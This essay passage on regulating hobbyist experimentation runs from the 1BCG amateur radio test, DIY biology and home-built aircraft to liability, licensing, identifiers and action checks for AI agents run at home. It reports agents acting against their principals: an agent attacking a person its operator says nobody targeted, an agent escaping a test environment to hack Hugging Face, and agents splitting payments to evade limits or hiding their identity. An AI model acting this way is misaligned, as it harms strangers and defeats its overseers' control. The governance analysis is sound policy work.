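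Six members of the Radio Club of America built a station for the test in Greenwich, Connecticut, with the call sign 1BCG. It cost little more than $1,000, at a time when radio companies were spending millions on long-wave equipment. Radio Club of America's *1BCG Commemorative Issue* (1950) celebrates the club's own achievement, but it reprints logs and technical papers from the time. The transmitter drew 990 watts and drove a current of 6 amperes through an antenna with a resistance of 15.5 ohms, so the power in the antenna was

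$$P = I^2R = 6^2 \times 15.5 \approx 558\ \text{watts}$$

According to the accepted theory, 200-metre signals could travel at most 600 miles over water. Godley heard 1BCG on the night of December 9, and two nights later copied a complete 12-word message. An amateur in the Netherlands, about 3,800 miles from the station, missed only one word of it. Listeners also identified many other American stations, including two that used less than 50 watts. Then conditions changed, and Godley heard no American amateurs for the rest of the tests.

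The station transmitted on 230 metres, above the usual amateur limit. Its builders had aimed for about 200, but the antenna's resistance at 230 metres was half that at 210, which may be why they chose the longer wavelength.

Two-way contact took another two years. In November 1923 Fred Schnell and John Reinartz, both in Connecticut, exchanged messages with Léon Deloy in Nice at a wavelength of about 100 metres.

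### Did the limit cause the discovery?

The best evidence that the limit on amateurs' wavelengths made a difference is that professionals had neglected short waves by choice. In *Radio Telegraphy*, Marconi (1922) told American engineers that the study of very short waves was a "somewhat neglected branch of the art". In the lecture, which Radio Broadcast (1922) printed in part, he blamed the rapid success of long waves, which "distracted practically all attention and research from the short waves". Amateurs would probably have made the same choice if they could, since some had sought special licences for longer waves, which carried further. The limit kept thousands of curious people in a part of the spectrum that most experts ignored.

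But the limit had been in force for nine years before anyone heard 1BCG in Scotland, and the government had closed all amateur stations for more than two of those years. In the meantime, the vacuum tube had made a large difference, because it could produce a steady wave at high frequencies and amplify a very weak signal at the receiver. Signals from a few older spark transmitters also crossed the Atlantic in December 1921, so the receiver may have mattered more than the transmitter.

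Professionals were also returning to short waves. Marconi recalled in Radio Broadcast (1926) that in 1917 at Genoa he resumed his early work on reflected beams. According to a book review in Technology and Society, armies on both sides of the First World War had found that short waves had advantages, such as smaller antennas. Edwin Armstrong, who helped build 1BCG, credited Marconi and the engineer C. S. Franklin with the later discovery that made a worldwide service possible. Armstrong was not a typical hobbyist himself, since he had already invented the superheterodyne receiver.

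Professionals would therefore probably have found the long range of short waves without the amateurs, though perhaps some years later. The limit redirected the amateurs' effort and probably made the discovery happen sooner, but it wasn't the only cause. In 1923, just as the amateurs were succeeding, the government held them back by reserving wavelengths below 150 metres. They needed special permission to experiment there until it opened four new bands to them in July 1924.

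Amateurs' freedom within their limit mattered at least as much as the limit itself. They could build any transmitter that met a few technical rules, and no official had to approve the experiment. An official who approved only promising experiments would have refused this one on the basis of the Austin–Cohen formula. Yeang adds that amateurs later worked with US Navy researchers to identify the "skip zone", a region where a signal disappears before it returns farther away. This work helped lead to the experiments that gave direct evidence of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere.

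### Home biology in Germany and Britain

German law allows genetic engineering only in a registered or approved facility, even when the organism is harmless. For the lowest-risk work, the operator must notify the state authorities and appoint a project leader and a biosafety officer. The project leader normally needs a science degree, three years of experience and a recognised safety course. *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, by Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, lists the maximum penalties for working outside such a facility as a €50,000 fine or three years in prison. The prison term is for the more serious offences, such as releasing a modified organism without permission.

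Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 are easier for a hobbyist to meet. Anyone who wants to modify an organism must assess the risks, take competent advice, notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of the premises and pay a fee. In the lowest-risk class, work can start once the HSE acknowledges the notice, and later projects of the same class at the same premises need no further notice. Riskier work requires a notice for each activity or the HSE's consent.

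| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a hobbyist modify harmless bacteria at home? | Only if the home meets the standards for a registered facility | Yes, after a risk assessment and a notice to the HSE | Generally yes, without asking anyone |
| Who must be qualified? | The project leader and the biosafety officer | Whoever advises on the risk assessment | Nobody |

German hobbyists can still copy and analyse DNA at home, and they can build instruments, which make up many of the hobby's successful inventions. Zulkefli and colleagues list two low-cost machines for copying DNA, OpenPCR and Bento Lab, and the laboratory robots of Opentrons, a company that started at the Genspace community laboratory. An inventor could design all of these without altering an organism. The German rule is a much greater obstacle to projects such as Open Insulin, whose volunteers want to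 engineer microbes that make insulin cheaply.

The German rule does protect beginners from dangers they can't see. Zulkefli and colleagues report that some home gene-editing kits were contaminated with drug-resistant bacteria that can cause disease. A customer could have grown those bacteria in the kitchen even by following the instructions perfectly.

### Did British rules close British laboratories?

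According to Eireiner, DIY biology in Britain peaked around 2016 and 2017 and then declined. The HSE's current rules date from 2014, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the decline.

However, the hobby kept growing for two or three years after the rules took effect. The duty to notify the HSE of premises wasn't new either, because the previous regulations, from 2000, already included it. The rules probably also favoured shared laboratories over home ones. A single notice covers the premises, so twenty members can split the fee and paperwork that a person at home would have to handle alone.

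The rules may still have added to the strain, because they required risk assessments and the volunteer organisers were already overstretched. High rents and the pandemic were more direct threats. Fashion probably contributed too, since gene editing was new and exciting in the mid-2010s and some newcomers were bound to lose interest once they found out how slow laboratory work is.

Canada added no new rules for hobbyists, but its community laboratories also stayed few and small, so light regulation was evidently not enough for them to thrive. The rules were probably a minor cause of the decline of Britain's community laboratories. A better test would compare laboratories that did genetic modification with those that never did. If the rules were to blame, the first group should have closed much more often.

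### Counting the cost

Fees and paperwork are the easiest costs to count, and they weigh most heavily on small projects. At the average British wage that von Hippel and colleagues used, £114 a day, their typical home invention cost

$$4.8 \times £114 + £101 \approx £648$$

If a rule added a £200 fee and two days of forms, with the time valued at £228, a hobbyist's project would cost £428 more, an increase of 66%. A company with a budget of a million pounds would hardly notice the same rule. Private charges can have this effect too. A supplier's price rise for users of AI agents works much like a licence fee.

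Delays can prevent an experiment as well as make it more expensive. The builders of 1BCG decided to set up their station on November 18, 1921, sent their first signals on November 30 and reached Scotland on December 9. If an official had taken a month to approve the design, they would have missed the transatlantic test.

People who never start are the hardest to count, because they don't appear in any agency's records. For example, nobody counted the rocket flyers who gave up during the nine-year lawsuit over propellant. An agency could estimate the number of people a rule deterred by surveying those who asked about a permit but never applied, or by introducing the rule in some regions before others. But it could still only guess what those people would have made.

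Some hobbyists respond to a strict rule by moving their work abroad or hiding it. Their inventions may survive, so they shouldn't be counted among those who gave up. If a rule drives away 100 builders, of whom 60 stop and 40 carry on in secret, society loses the inventions of the 60 and its oversight of the 40. Losing that oversight also makes the rule less safe.

### Home-built aircraft

The United States regulates home-built aircraft in a way that keeps most of these losses small. A manufacturer that wants to sell a finished aeroplane has to prove that the design meets detailed federal standards, which can take years and cost many millions of dollars. An amateur doesn't have to meet those standards, but must accept limits on how the aircraft is built and flown.

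The builder or builders of a home-built aeroplane must do more than half of the construction work, for education or recreation, but they may start from a kit. This requirement stops companies from selling finished aeroplanes as home-built, and it means at least one person knows the machine thoroughly. The builder can then qualify to do its yearly inspections.

Before the first flight, an FAA inspector or a private person authorised by the FAA examines the aircraft and the builder's records. The inspector looks for visible faults and evidence of who did the work, but doesn't certify that the design is sound.

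Flight testing is the main check on the design. The FAA assigns each aircraft an area away from crowded places, where it must usually fly for at least 25 hours if it has a certified combination of engine and propeller, or 40 hours if it doesn't. Builders can now complete a set programme of tests instead. They can't carry passengers during this phase, although a qualified second pilot may help. At two hours a week, 40 hours would take 20 weeks, but the builder spends them flying, which is why most people build an aeroplane. After a major change, the aircraft must go through another, shorter test phase.

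Once the tests are over, the aircraft can leave the area and carry passengers, though not for hire. A notice in the cabin warns them that it doesn't meet the federal standards for ordinary aircraft.

Home builders have used this freedom well. In the 1970s Burt Rutan showed amateurs, with his VariEze, how to make a fast, efficient aeroplane from foam and fibreglass. The founders of Cirrus began with a kit aircraft in the 1980s and later made one of the most popular factory-built light aeroplanes, which comes with a parachute for the whole aircraft.

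The accident record is considerably worse than that of other private flying. In a 2012 study, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet. In 2011 they had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. Compared with the rest of the fleet, the number of fatal accidents per aircraft was therefore

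$$\frac{21/10}{79/90} \approx 2.4$$

times as high. The gap per hour in the air is probably wider, since home-built aircraft tend to fly less. Most of the people who die in these crashes are on board, and the test area gives people on the ground some protection during the riskiest flights.

The NTSB also found that many accidents happened early in an aircraft's life or soon after a new owner bought it, and that more than half of the aircraft that crashed in 2011 had been bought used. The test phase covers new aircraft but not new owners, so someone who buys a ten-year-old home-built aeroplane can take a passenger on their first flight in it, even if they know little about how it handles.

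## Who answers in law when a hobbyist's agent causes harm?

Hobbyists were liable for the damage they caused long before they had safety codes. Someone whose home-made rocket damages a neighbour's roof can expect to pay for it, whether or not they belong to a club. Ordinary law also covers harm caused by AI agents, but an agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible. That could be the operator, the developer of the scaffold or the supplier of the model.

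### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 an American appeals court had to decide whether a user or a developer was answerable for an AI agent's actions. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for the user. When the user asks for an item on Amazon.com, the agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch to keep its agents off the site. But Comet didn't send the line of text that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it.

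Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information from it, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off the site. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

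Judge Milan Smith (2026) cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, on behalf of a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Smith concluded that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, but the user's browser did, so it was the user who accessed Amazon.

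Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had simply assumed in that case that Power accessed Facebook's computers. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He warned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

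On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). In September the court denied the request and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

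### What the ruling means for someone who runs an agent at home

By the same reasoning, when an OpenClaw agent accesses a website, the law would probably treat its operator as the person accessing it. The operator's machine connects to the website, while the model's supplier receives text and returns the next step, roughly as Perplexity's servers did. The scaffold's developers are further removed, because they only gave away the software.

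This is an inference from a narrow decision. Smith limited the ruling to "access" under the two hacking laws and to the facts before the court. He left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as the one who gains access, and whether Perplexity might be liable for the agent's actions under other kinds of law. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, so a user who sends one there could be breaking a contract.

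In comments following McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what developers do to help their users. Goldman writes that the developer would become the responsible party at some "undefined and currently invisible line", and asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against the users.

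The ruling gives even less guidance about an agent that chooses its own targets. Comet's users had asked their agent to shop on Amazon, but MJ Rathbun's operator says nobody asked for the attack on Scott Shambaugh. At the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel answered that the agent is a tool, so the question becomes whether the person using it had intent.

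### An operator who meant no harm

Under the CFAA, an operator who intended unauthorized access can be convicted without having intended the damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant to disrupt them. Techdirt points out that Morris wrote and released the program himself, so there was no doubt about who was responsible.

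An operator who tells an agent to break into a server is therefore in much the same position as Morris, even if the agent does more damage than expected. But an operator who asks an agent to fix bugs has a good defence if it breaks into a server to do so without their knowledge. That defence weakens if they find out and let the agent continue.

AI companies have had the same problem. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Techdirt reports a general view that neither company will probably be charged, partly because no human decided to break in. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that "nobody is quite sure" of the answer.

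*Negligence* doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that approving every post about a named person would take $200 of an operator's time a year and would prevent a 1% chance of $50,000 in harm. The expected loss is $500, so a careful operator would check the posts. Courts rarely have real figures for any of this, but the formula shows why the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would look bad in court. Asking would have cost very little.

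The harm must also be foreseeable, though only in its general kind. Before February 2026, an operator could plausibly have said that nobody expects a coding agent to attack a volunteer. That excuse gets weaker with each publicised case. Self-modification makes foreseeability harder to judge. An operator whose agent went wrong as suddenly as the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation might have been unlucky rather than careless. An operator who let an agent rewrite its own rules and kept no record of the changes would be harder to excuse.

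Negligence law is most useful to victims of physical injury or property damage. American courts often reject claims for purely financial loss or for distress alone. So far, agents run at home have mostly caused these kinds of harm or damaged people's reputations.

Harm to reputation falls under *defamation* law. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact to others and was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which is nearly impossible if the operator never read the article. A private person could argue that letting an agent publish unread articles about people is negligent. MJ Rathbun's factual errors might support such a claim, but a court could treat the accusation of discrimination as opinion, which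 isn't defamatory.

The operator's legal position may get worse once they know about the article. Under an old American rule, someone who knows that a defamatory message is on their property and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable as its publisher. Courts have applied the rule to graffiti on a bar's wall, and a victim could argue that it should cover an agent's blog. English law is tougher on publishers, because a claimant who shows serious harm to their reputation doesn't have to prove that the statement was false or that anyone was careless.

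Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as companies. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

### A trustee's duties

Some lawyers look to older law for a stricter standard. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma of NYU School of Law compares an OpenClaw agent to a trustee, who manages something on another person's behalf. Both have continuing authority and use their own judgement. A trustee must be loyal to the person who benefits, but nobody can sue an agent, and Ma notes that its "fiduciary duty" is only a system prompt.

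Ma doesn't say who should bear the duty instead. It could fall on the agent's provider or operator. A provider with a trustee's duties would have to put the user's interests first and could not, for example, let an agent steer its user towards products that earn the provider a commission. A duty on the operator would make sense if the agent managed someone else's affairs, such as an elderly parent's bank account.

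Neither version would help strangers much. A trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiary, and the beneficiary of an agent run at home is usually its operator. Shambaugh was not a beneficiary, so someone in that position would still have to rely on negligence or defamation.

### Where AI statutes stop

Most agents count as AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). However, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for use in courts or school admissions. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper also argues that the Act depends on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for an agent that adapts.

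The Act exempts individuals who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of a "deployer", its term for a user. Someone who runs OpenClaw to sort their own email therefore doesn't have those duties. The exemption doesn't cover "providers", who develop a system and release it or put it into service under their own name, even for free. A hobbyist who writes a new agent could be a provider.

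Free and open-source systems are mostly exempt too, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or are subject to its transparency rules. One transparency rule requires providers to design a system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That rule is probably the part of the Act most relevant to hobbyists who write agents for others to use.

American frontier-model laws don't reach hobbyists at all. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A good home graphics card might perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take

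$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{14}} = 10^{12}\ \text{seconds} \approx 32{,}000\ \text{years}$$

An OpenClaw operator usually doesn't train a model. The legislature was concerned with the dangers of the most powerful models, and its thresholds exempt small developers from the rules. The thresholds don't measure how much harm someone can do by connecting a finished model to an email account.

### The letter from four British regulators

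On November 16, 2026, four British regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI about personal AI agents. The regulators were the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and Ofcom, which work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the DRCF (2026), the letter describes their joint work and what they expect of firms that bring these products to market.

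Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the UK regulators' letter on personal AI agents as a warning to large technology companies to talk to regulators before launching. The regulators complained that firms' engagement had "not been consistently early or open". KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which relies on two other published accounts, adds that firms must address fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and must leave users in control.

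The letter followed the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), an October statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. KBY Technologies quotes it as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses organisations, in this case firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

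None of this is aimed at a person running an agent at home, but existing law may still apply to them. Data protection law, for instance, exempts purely household activities, but the EU's highest court held in 2003, when its rulings bound Britain, that posting other people's personal details on a website open to everyone falls outside that exemption. An operator whose agent researches a stranger and publishes the results could therefore have the same legal duties as an organisation that handles personal data.

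### Suing afterwards or asking permission first

Liability places very little burden on careful builders. The programmer vmxd, whose Automaton earned nothing, apparently harmed nobody and so would owe nothing. Under a licensing system, vmxd would have had to spend time or money before the experiment began. Liability also doesn't require an official to predict which experiments are dangerous, and a lawsuit can produce evidence that people couldn't otherwise get. A court could order MJ Rathbun's operator to hand over the messages and file history that would show who wanted the attack.

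But the victim first has to find the operator. American law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, so suing the host is rarely an option. A victim can file a claim against an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order websites and email companies to identify the account holder. Many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit, to protect anonymous speech. The records may then lead to a false name or a foreign country, and by then the victim has usually had to pay a lawyer.

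An operator who loses may also be unable to pay. If *q* is the chance that the victim identifies the operator and wins, *H* the harm and *W* what the operator can pay, the operator's expected payment is

$$q \times \min(H, W)$$

Suppose an agent does $200,000 of harm, the operator has $20,000, and *q*, the chance that the operator has to pay, is 10%. The expected payment is $2,000, or 1% of the harm. An operator who thought only about money would have little reason to spend more than $2,000 on preventing the harm. For a catastrophe, the expected payment would be close to 0% of the harm.

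Very small harms are also a problem, because nobody sues over them. Citizens band radio interfered with television reception for millions of people, but few of them lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. If a hobbyist's agent wasted ten minutes for each of 10,000 strangers, the total would be almost 1,700 hours, and the hobbyist would probably never face a claim.

### Would insurance help?

Insurance can cover harm that an operator can't afford to pay for. It can also make operators more careful, as it does in rocket clubs. An insurer could require an agent builder to keep logs, limit the agent's spending and approve its public posts, and charge higher premiums to builders who refused.

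A hobbyist's home insurance may cover only some of the harm an agent causes. A standard American homeowner's policy covers accidental injury and property damage, but it often covers defamation only as an extra and excludes harm the owner intended. An insurer would struggle to price a special policy for agents, because nobody knows how many agents hobbyists run at home or how often they cause harm.

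If insurance were voluntary, careless and malicious people would be the least likely to buy it. Making it compulsory would require a way to identify who runs an agent, and even that might not be enough. American cars have number plates and almost every state requires insurance, yet around one driver in seven is uninsured.

Britain compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, passing the cost on to their customers. A similar fund for agents could compensate people who never find out who harmed them. But too few agent builders have insurance to fund it this way, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a charge on commercial models. With that charge, people who run open-weight models on their own hardware would pay nothing towards the harm their agents cause.

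## Could agent builders be licensed or registered?

Lawsuits and compulsory insurance both depend on knowing who runs an agent. A licence or a register would put that person's name on file before anything went wrong. As of December 2026, no national rule in the United States or China, and no EU rule, requires a private person to get a licence or register before running an agent at home for their own use. Researchers and lawmakers have suggested that a government could test the operator, give each agent an identifier, require permits for a few dangerous features, or have someone check an agent's most serious actions, whoever built it.

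### Testing the operator

Under a licensing scheme modelled on amateur radio's, an applicant would study a published set of questions, pass an exam, give the authority a name and address, and receive a licence number. Running an agent without a licence would be an offence. An operator whose neglected agent harmed someone could lose the licence and would then have to shut the agent down.

The exam would be most useful if it tested practical skills. An examiner could start an agent that begins emailing strangers halfway through the session, then ask the candidate to stop it, cancel its passwords and find the file that had changed. Another task could be spotting a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Questions about particular programs would date quickly, since OpenClaw is only a year old.

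A licensing exam can teach people how to supervise an agent, but it can't make them do it. MJ Rathbun's operator, who had the skill to set up a sandbox, might well have passed one.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence helps with enforcement as well as teaching. If officials found an unlicensed operator, they could stop the operator's agent without first proving negligence or defamation. Beginners would also hear about the dangers before their first mistake.

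Opponents can point out that most of the cost would fall on people whose agents never hurt anyone. Suppose that a licence costs each operator *c*, that the average operator's agents would otherwise do harm worth *H* over the life of the licence, and that licensing prevents a fraction *r* of it. The licence is worth having only if

$$r \times H > c$$

If the exam takes time worth $150 and prevents a fifth of the harm, *H* must be more than $750 for the requirement to be worthwhile. Nobody knows the real value of *H*. The formula also leaves out the inventions lost when the exam discourages people from building.

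Exemptions would reduce the burden of licensing. The Radio Act of 1912 required no licence for receivers, and the closest equivalent is an agent that only reads and drafts text for its owner. People who use an agent inside a company's service, where the company controls the tools, could be exempt too. But a home-built agent can install an email program overnight and start sending messages, like a transmitter. The exemption should therefore depend on something the agent can't change, such as an account without permission to send messages or make payments.

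Unlicensed operators would be hard to catch, because an email from an unlicensed agent looks like any other email.

### A call sign for each agent

An identifier would help people outside the operator's home recognise an agent and complain about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with a chatbot. The ID would combine a unique string of characters with information about the instance, such as safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it had started. The company that runs the AI for its users would issue the ID, and the agent would send it with every request to a website.

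Websites have reasons to ask agents for an ID. If an agent floods a forum with spam, the forum can block its account, but the agent can continue elsewhere. With an ID, the forum could report the agent to the company that runs it, which could shut it down everywhere. Sites could also encourage agents to identify themselves by limiting how many requests agents without IDs can make. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments at first, mainly for large payments and for services that contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

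An ID is useful only if people can trust it. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can prevent much of this, though they can't stop an owner from lending an ID to someone else.

An agent that someone runs at home has no company to issue its ID. Chan and colleagues leave this problem for later work, but suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls the website but doesn't check the applicant's identity. An ID from a similar service would show that two requests came from the same agent, but someone harmed by the agent still wouldn't know whom to sue.

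In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable people, so that every agent's actions can be traced to a human. A national registry would list each company's owners and its public key, a number anyone can use to check the company's digital signature. A shop could then confirm in a fraction of a second that an agent acts for the company, and perhaps also check its spending limit, such as $100. Arbel and colleagues expect that too few people would join voluntarily, so the law would have to require them to.

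Registering an agent's owner would often be more useful than registering the agent. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and their separate identifiers would all have led to OpenAI. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) also argues that identifiable operators should be held accountable, because people can escape an agent's bad reputation by copying, replacing or reconfiguring it.

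But a public directory of operators could be dangerous. American radio amateurs accept that strangers can look up their mailing addresses, but someone whose agent has angered thousands of people might not feel safe with their address made public. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal a list linking IDs to users, and that an overreaching government could demand it. It would be safer to let the issuer keep a user's name private until a court ordered its release. Researchers still have to work out when an ID should reveal its user, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

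The penalty for misuse would be losing the ID, and sites that require one would then block the agent. An operator could avoid this by having the agent use an ordinary web browser without identifying itself, as Perplexity's Comet did on Amazon. Websites cannot reliably detect an agent that pretends to be a person.

### Permits for dangerous features

A narrower scheme would leave most hobbyists alone and require a permit only for agents with certain powers, such as copying themselves onto rented servers or controlling more than a set amount of money. The applicant would name a person who can stop every copy, explain how that person would do it, and accept a limit on copies or spending. Officials could fine anyone who used these powers without a permit. Server companies and payment services would probably do much of the enforcement, since they could ask for a permit number and close the accounts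 of customers who don't have one.

Automaton would need a permit for most of what makes it unusual, and its creator would have to give up the idea of an agent with no human operator. Supporters of licensing would consider this a benefit, while opponents would object that the permit would also burden harmless experiments such as vmxd's.

The law would have to define each feature precisely. An OpenClaw owner who moves a workspace to a new laptop has copied an agent, but few people would want to require a permit for that. The rule could cover only copies that an agent starts without its owner's approval. A spending limit is easier to write, though an agent could evade it by splitting a large payment into small ones. Agents that write their own tools are harder to regulate because they might gain a restricted power without their owners' knowledge. Owners would need to block these powers from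 the start, for example by giving the agent a prepaid card instead of access to a bank account.

### Checks on actions

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes controlling what an agent can carry out, regardless of its reasoning. Society already treats doctors this way. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions, and a valid registration.

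Before taking a high-risk action, an agent would have to describe it to a central service, the hub. The hub replies with a random code for that request and a list of the required evidence. The agent collects the evidence from independent services, each of which checks one fact and signs its answer, together with the code and an expiry time. The hub then checks the signatures, codes and expiry times and applies a fixed rule to the facts. If anything is missing or out of date, it refuses. If everything is in order, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a log that makes later tampering evident.

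One of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples is an agent that wants to release new software to the public:

| Who signs the evidence | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| The testing service | All tests passed, and the tests cover at least 80% of the code |
| The code-review service | At least two approvals and no unresolved comments |
| The security scanner | No weaknesses rated critical or high |

The agent can carry these signed answers to the hub but can't forge them. It also can't reuse old answers, because they have a different code. This makes the method well suited to self-modifying agents, since the check doesn't depend on who built the agent or whether it has rewritten its instructions. The builder doesn't need a licence, and an agent that fails the check can't complete the action.

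However, the design assumes that the agent can't act without the hub. A company can arrange this for its own systems, but hobbyists often give an agent their own passwords, and could remove any hub they had installed themselves. The bank or software library that the agent tries to use would therefore have to run the check. If the bank applied the same check to all its customers, it wouldn't need to identify which were agents.

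Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several other weaknesses. A signature proves who supplied a fact but doesn't prove that the fact is true. An agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. Someone also has to decide which actions need checks, and collecting evidence is too slow and expensive for routine ones. So far the design exists only as a demonstration program.

It would also have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because no service can certify that an article about a person is fair, even if a testing service can certify that code works. A blog host could ask for proof that a human had approved the article, but that would stop only an operator who wasn't paying attention.

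### Approving an agent that changes

Any scheme that approves the agent itself has to deal with changes to the agent after approval. The strictest solution is to approve an exact set of files. An inspector could calculate a *hash* of the files, a short code that changes if even one character does, and the approval would last only as long as the hash stayed the same. An OpenClaw agent would therefore lose its approval the first time it wrote a note in its daily log.

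Leaving the notes out of the hash would solve this, but it would make the approval much less meaningful. Shao and colleagues found that an agent's own notes can make it less safe.

Periodic inspections have a similar problem. Suppose that an agent changes itself once a night and that each change has a small, independent chance *d* of making it unsafe. The chance that no unsafe change has occurred after *n* nights is

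$$(1-d)^n$$

If *d* is one in a thousand, this falls to about 69% after a year, so an annual inspection would come too late for almost a third of the agents. That value of *d* is only an assumption, but even rare mistakes add up when an agent changes every night. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the occasional oversight the EU's AI Act relies on doesn't give regulators the tools to supervise agents effectively.

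Another option is to repeat the approval after every major change, as the FAA requires a new test phase after major changes to home-built aircraft. This requires deciding which changes are major. Chan and colleagues would issue a new system identifier when the underlying model is replaced or retrained. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun would have received a new identifier whenever its operator switched models, but not after an edit to SOUL.md that made it more aggressive.

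Regulators of medical devices have a more promising method. In the United States, the maker of a device that contains AI can get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Hobbyists could use a simple version, in which the agent may rewrite its notes and skills but can't change its spending limit, its logs or the off switch. The inspector would approve the sandbox that enforces these limits, since the sandbox stays the same while the agent changes.

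Inspecting the sandbox would reassure an honest owner more than a stranger, because the owner controls the computer and can take the agent out of the sandbox afterwards. Some processors can send a signed statement of which software they have loaded, so a website could in principle check the sandbox remotely. But hobbyists would then need particular hardware and would have to ask for a new approval whenever they improved the sandbox.

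### What lawmakers have proposed

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest of any American bill to registering hobbyists, though it is mainly about online shopping and competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use agents of their choice through a special interface. Before an agent could use that interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), possibly just by declaring that it met the requirements. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

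The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) defines "provider" to include a user who runs an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist would have to register before using the interface. Warner introduced the bill on July 21. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as assuming that people get their agents from someone else, and notes that it doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser, though many agents that people run at home reach websites that way.

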